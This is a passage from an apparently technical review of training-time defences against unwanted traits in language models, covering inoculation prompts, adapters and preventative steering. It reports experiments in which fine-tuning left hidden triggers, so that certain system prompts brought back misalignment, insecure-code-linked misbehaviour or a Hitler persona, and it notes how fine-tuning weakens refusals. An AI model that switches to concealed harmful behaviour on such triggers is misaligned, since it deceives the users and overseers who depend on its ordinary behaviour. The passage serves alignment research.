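An inoculation prompt that spelled out the cipher's rule didn't stop the model from learning the cipher. The original model can't write in the cipher even when told how, so the prompt barely makes the encoded replies more likely. The equivalent in the flattery example would be a vector that multiplies the odds by 1.

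Prompts also failed in two other setups where they couldn't produce the unwanted trait. A safety-trained model refused to write hate speech, and a base model didn't reliably follow instructions to be sycophantic. Adapters suppressed the trait in both, though only partly in the base model. Ablation did slightly better than prompts across the three setups.

Preventative steering worked on the cipher and on hate speech but not on the base model's sycophancy. Its success on the cipher is surprising, because one fixed vector added at every token could hardly carry out a rule that changes with each letter. The steering may have worked in some way other than supplying the cipher.

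A developer would have to train an adapter that has a dangerous ability before using it against that ability. That could be acceptable for a letter cipher, but it would be a serious drawback for knowledge of biological weapons.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

Inoculation prompting can make a trait depend on the prompt instead of preventing the model from learning it. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of harmful advice, with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt in front of every example. On average, the models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

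That prompt openly asks for bad behavior, so the increase alone doesn't prove that training left a hidden trigger. The evidence from harmless prompts is stronger. Dubiński and colleagues used the same inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 to write insecure code. The trained models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions under system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 and versions trained on secure code didn't do this under the same prompts.

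Even a prompt with the opposite meaning can act as a trigger. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each personal question asked for the answer in an unusual format. When a question asked for that format, the trained models called themselves Hitler in 31% of replies.

The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of them claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of replies. With the training prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%, well above the rate without inoculation. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the persona in a substantial share of replies. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models and raised the rate to 90%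 in others.

These results depend on the wording of the inoculation prompt. When the prompt was instead about well-known people of the twentieth century, the persona disappeared in every training run and returned only under very similar prompts.

Training a model on its own replies also helps in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using either its own wrong answers or another model's. Under the exact training prompt, about 12% of its answers to other questions were misaligned when it had learned from its own answers, compared with about 22% when it had learned from the other model's. Harmless and opposite prompts produced no misalignment in the model trained on its own answers. But in a similar test on Qwen3-32B, training on its own answers didn't substantially reduce misalignment.

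Other common remedies also leave triggers for the unwanted trait. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The model then gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 25%.

Kwon and colleagues investigated why some prompts trigger the behavior more strongly than others. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and measured its cosine similarity to the average activation on the inoculated training examples. They also used a separate text model to measure how similar each prompt's wording was to the inoculation prompt's. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and how strongly a prompt triggered the behavior. In the capitalization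 tests, the inoculation prompt was meant to stop the model from learning to write in capital letters.

| Behavior and model | Similar activations | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, Qwen 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, Qwen 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, Qwen 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A prompt therefore seems to trigger the behavior when it puts the model in a state similar to its state during training, whatever the prompt literally means. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation, which favors the activation measure but probably doesn't explain the large gap for capital letters. The results are correlations from two models in the same family, and Kwon and colleagues didn't edit the activations to test whether the similarity causes the behavior to return.

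Inoculation adapters should leave fewer triggers than inoculation prompting, because the training prompts are ordinary and the adapter is removed before people use the model. Riché and colleagues tested this in three setups with system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. Inoculation prompting left triggers of all four kinds, while the plain adapter left no new ones. The gated version left some weak triggers in one setup, and the version that gates both adapters left clear ones in two, though these were much weaker than those from inoculation prompting. The suppression was therefore easier to reverse in the versions that kept more of the wanted trait.

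An automated search for harmful prompts on two of the setups also found none that made models trained with the plain or gated adapter significantly more misaligned than the original model.

Models trained with adapters still showed the unwanted trait when a prompt directly asked for it. Models trained only on safe data did too, to a lesser extent. Riché and colleagues suspect that any such fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. These tests all used prompts to try to bring the trait back, so they don't show how easily further training would do it.

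### When training works against the vector

Bhalla and colleagues found that a vector may not keep its effect while the weights change, as the flattery example assumed it would. They used Dolci, a public preference dataset in which each example pairs a chosen reply with a rejected one. For some harmful requests, the chosen reply complies and the rejected one refuses. After training on Dolci, the models complied with more harmful requests than before.

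To counter this, Bhalla and colleagues tried to make models with 7 to 70 billion parameters learn more refusal from the same data. They first applied a refusal vector while the model processed the chosen replies. This didn't work very well, so they measured the vector's effect on refusal at a range of strengths before and after training. The vector had less effect on the models trained with steering, and recomputing it from the trained model only partly restored its effect.

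They suggest that the model learned to bypass the steering because the chosen replies taught the opposite of what the steering was meant to strengthen. This is plausible, but they didn't trace how the weights changed. If they are right, steering has a weakness similar to one suspected in ablation, where training can lower the loss by another route.

Steering toward refusal on the rejected replies worked better than on the chosen ones. The rejected replies teach the model not to refuse, and Bhalla and colleagues describe steering on them as explaining that lesson away instead of trying to amplify its opposite. The refusal vector also kept more of its effect. The flattery calculation doesn't show which reply to steer, because it covers training that makes one kind of reply more likely, whereas preference training also makes another reply less likely.

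Reward shaping was more consistent than either form of steering. It was the only method that fairly reliably increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Bhalla and colleagues think it works better because it changes the objective and leaves the model free to meet it in any way, whereas steering forces the change through one layer. Inoculation prompts did not consistently improve refusal, and the final comparison omits them.

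They also found side effects when traits tend to occur together. In separate runs, they tried to stop Llama-3.1-8B from learning one of five formatting habits: bold text, emoji, horizontal rules, tables or em dashes. All the methods also reduced habits other than the targeted one, which violates the assumption that the factors in the tilt are independent. Methods based on SAE features were more selective but reduced formatting less overall, probably because an SAE can split one habit across several narrow features.

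### Preventative steering and refusal

Training-time steering leaves no vector in the released model, but it can still change behavior with no obvious connection to the trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that earlier work recommended the method because it preserved MMLU scores, but did not check refusal. In November 2026, they fine-tuned three models on examples of either sycophancy or hallucination while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3.

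The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set, that succeeded with no vector and with the vector at full strength. The last column covers all strengths and both traits.

| Model | Hallucination, no vector | Hallucination, full strength | Sycophancy, no vector | Sycophancy, full strength | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 8.2 | 11.9 | 58.0–62.9 |
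| Qwen 7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 20 | 14 | 69.6–70.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 48 | 48 | 74.7–76.2 |

The hallucination vector cut attack success by 39 to 85 points, while MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points as the strength changed. The vector had much less effect on hallucination, the trait it was supposed to prevent, and the models still scored 70% or more for it at full strength. Most of the change in refusal came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96%.

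Here the side effect made the models safer, but probably by limiting damage from the fine-tuning. With no vector, attacks succeeded far more often on models trained on hallucination data than on models trained on sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data weakened refusal and that steering counteracted this. One possible reason is that inventing an answer and complying with a harmful request both involve answering when the model should decline. If the vector included some of that willingness to answer, steering with it during training would keep the model from learning that willingness as well as the hallucination. The audit had no random vector as a control, so it's unclear whether the effect is specific to the hallucination vector.

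The improvement didn't extend to every kind of unsafe request. On XSTest, a different set of prompts, the two Qwen models still complied with 25% to 43% of the unsafe prompts at the higher strengths. With the sycophancy vector, whether steering appeared to make a model safer depended on the test. In Qwen 14B, attack success ended where it started on HarmBench and fell from 67% to 61% on StrongREJECT, a similar benchmark, while unsafe compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

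The weak effect on hallucination seems to conflict with the results of Riché and colleagues, where preventative steering was among the best existing methods. The strength of the vector may be part of the reason. Riché and colleagues found that a strength of 5 worked better than 1, whereas Tang and colleagues went no higher than 3. If a vector supplies only part of a trait, the model still has to learn the rest in its weights. However, strengths aren't exactly comparable between different vectors and training data.

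Tang and colleagues also subtracted the same vectors during inference, but those results can't be compared directly with the results of preventative steering. They applied subtraction to the original models, which showed the traits only 4% to 34% of the time, and it brought every trait below 6%. Preventative steering had to counteract training data that raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. A fair comparison would subtract the vector from the model that had already learned the trait.

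The comparison also can't show which approach affects safety less, because Tang and colleagues didn't run the three safety tests with subtraction. They measured only the trait and coherence. Coherence stayed above 89% except when they subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama, where it fell to 40%. With preventative steering, coherence stayed flat or rose slightly.

Each result in the audit comes from a single training run, with no confidence intervals. Attack success on Llama fell to 14.5% at a strength of 2.25 and then rose to 22.0% at full strength, a difference that could be due to chance. The much larger drops with the hallucination vector appeared in all three models and are harder to attribute to chance.
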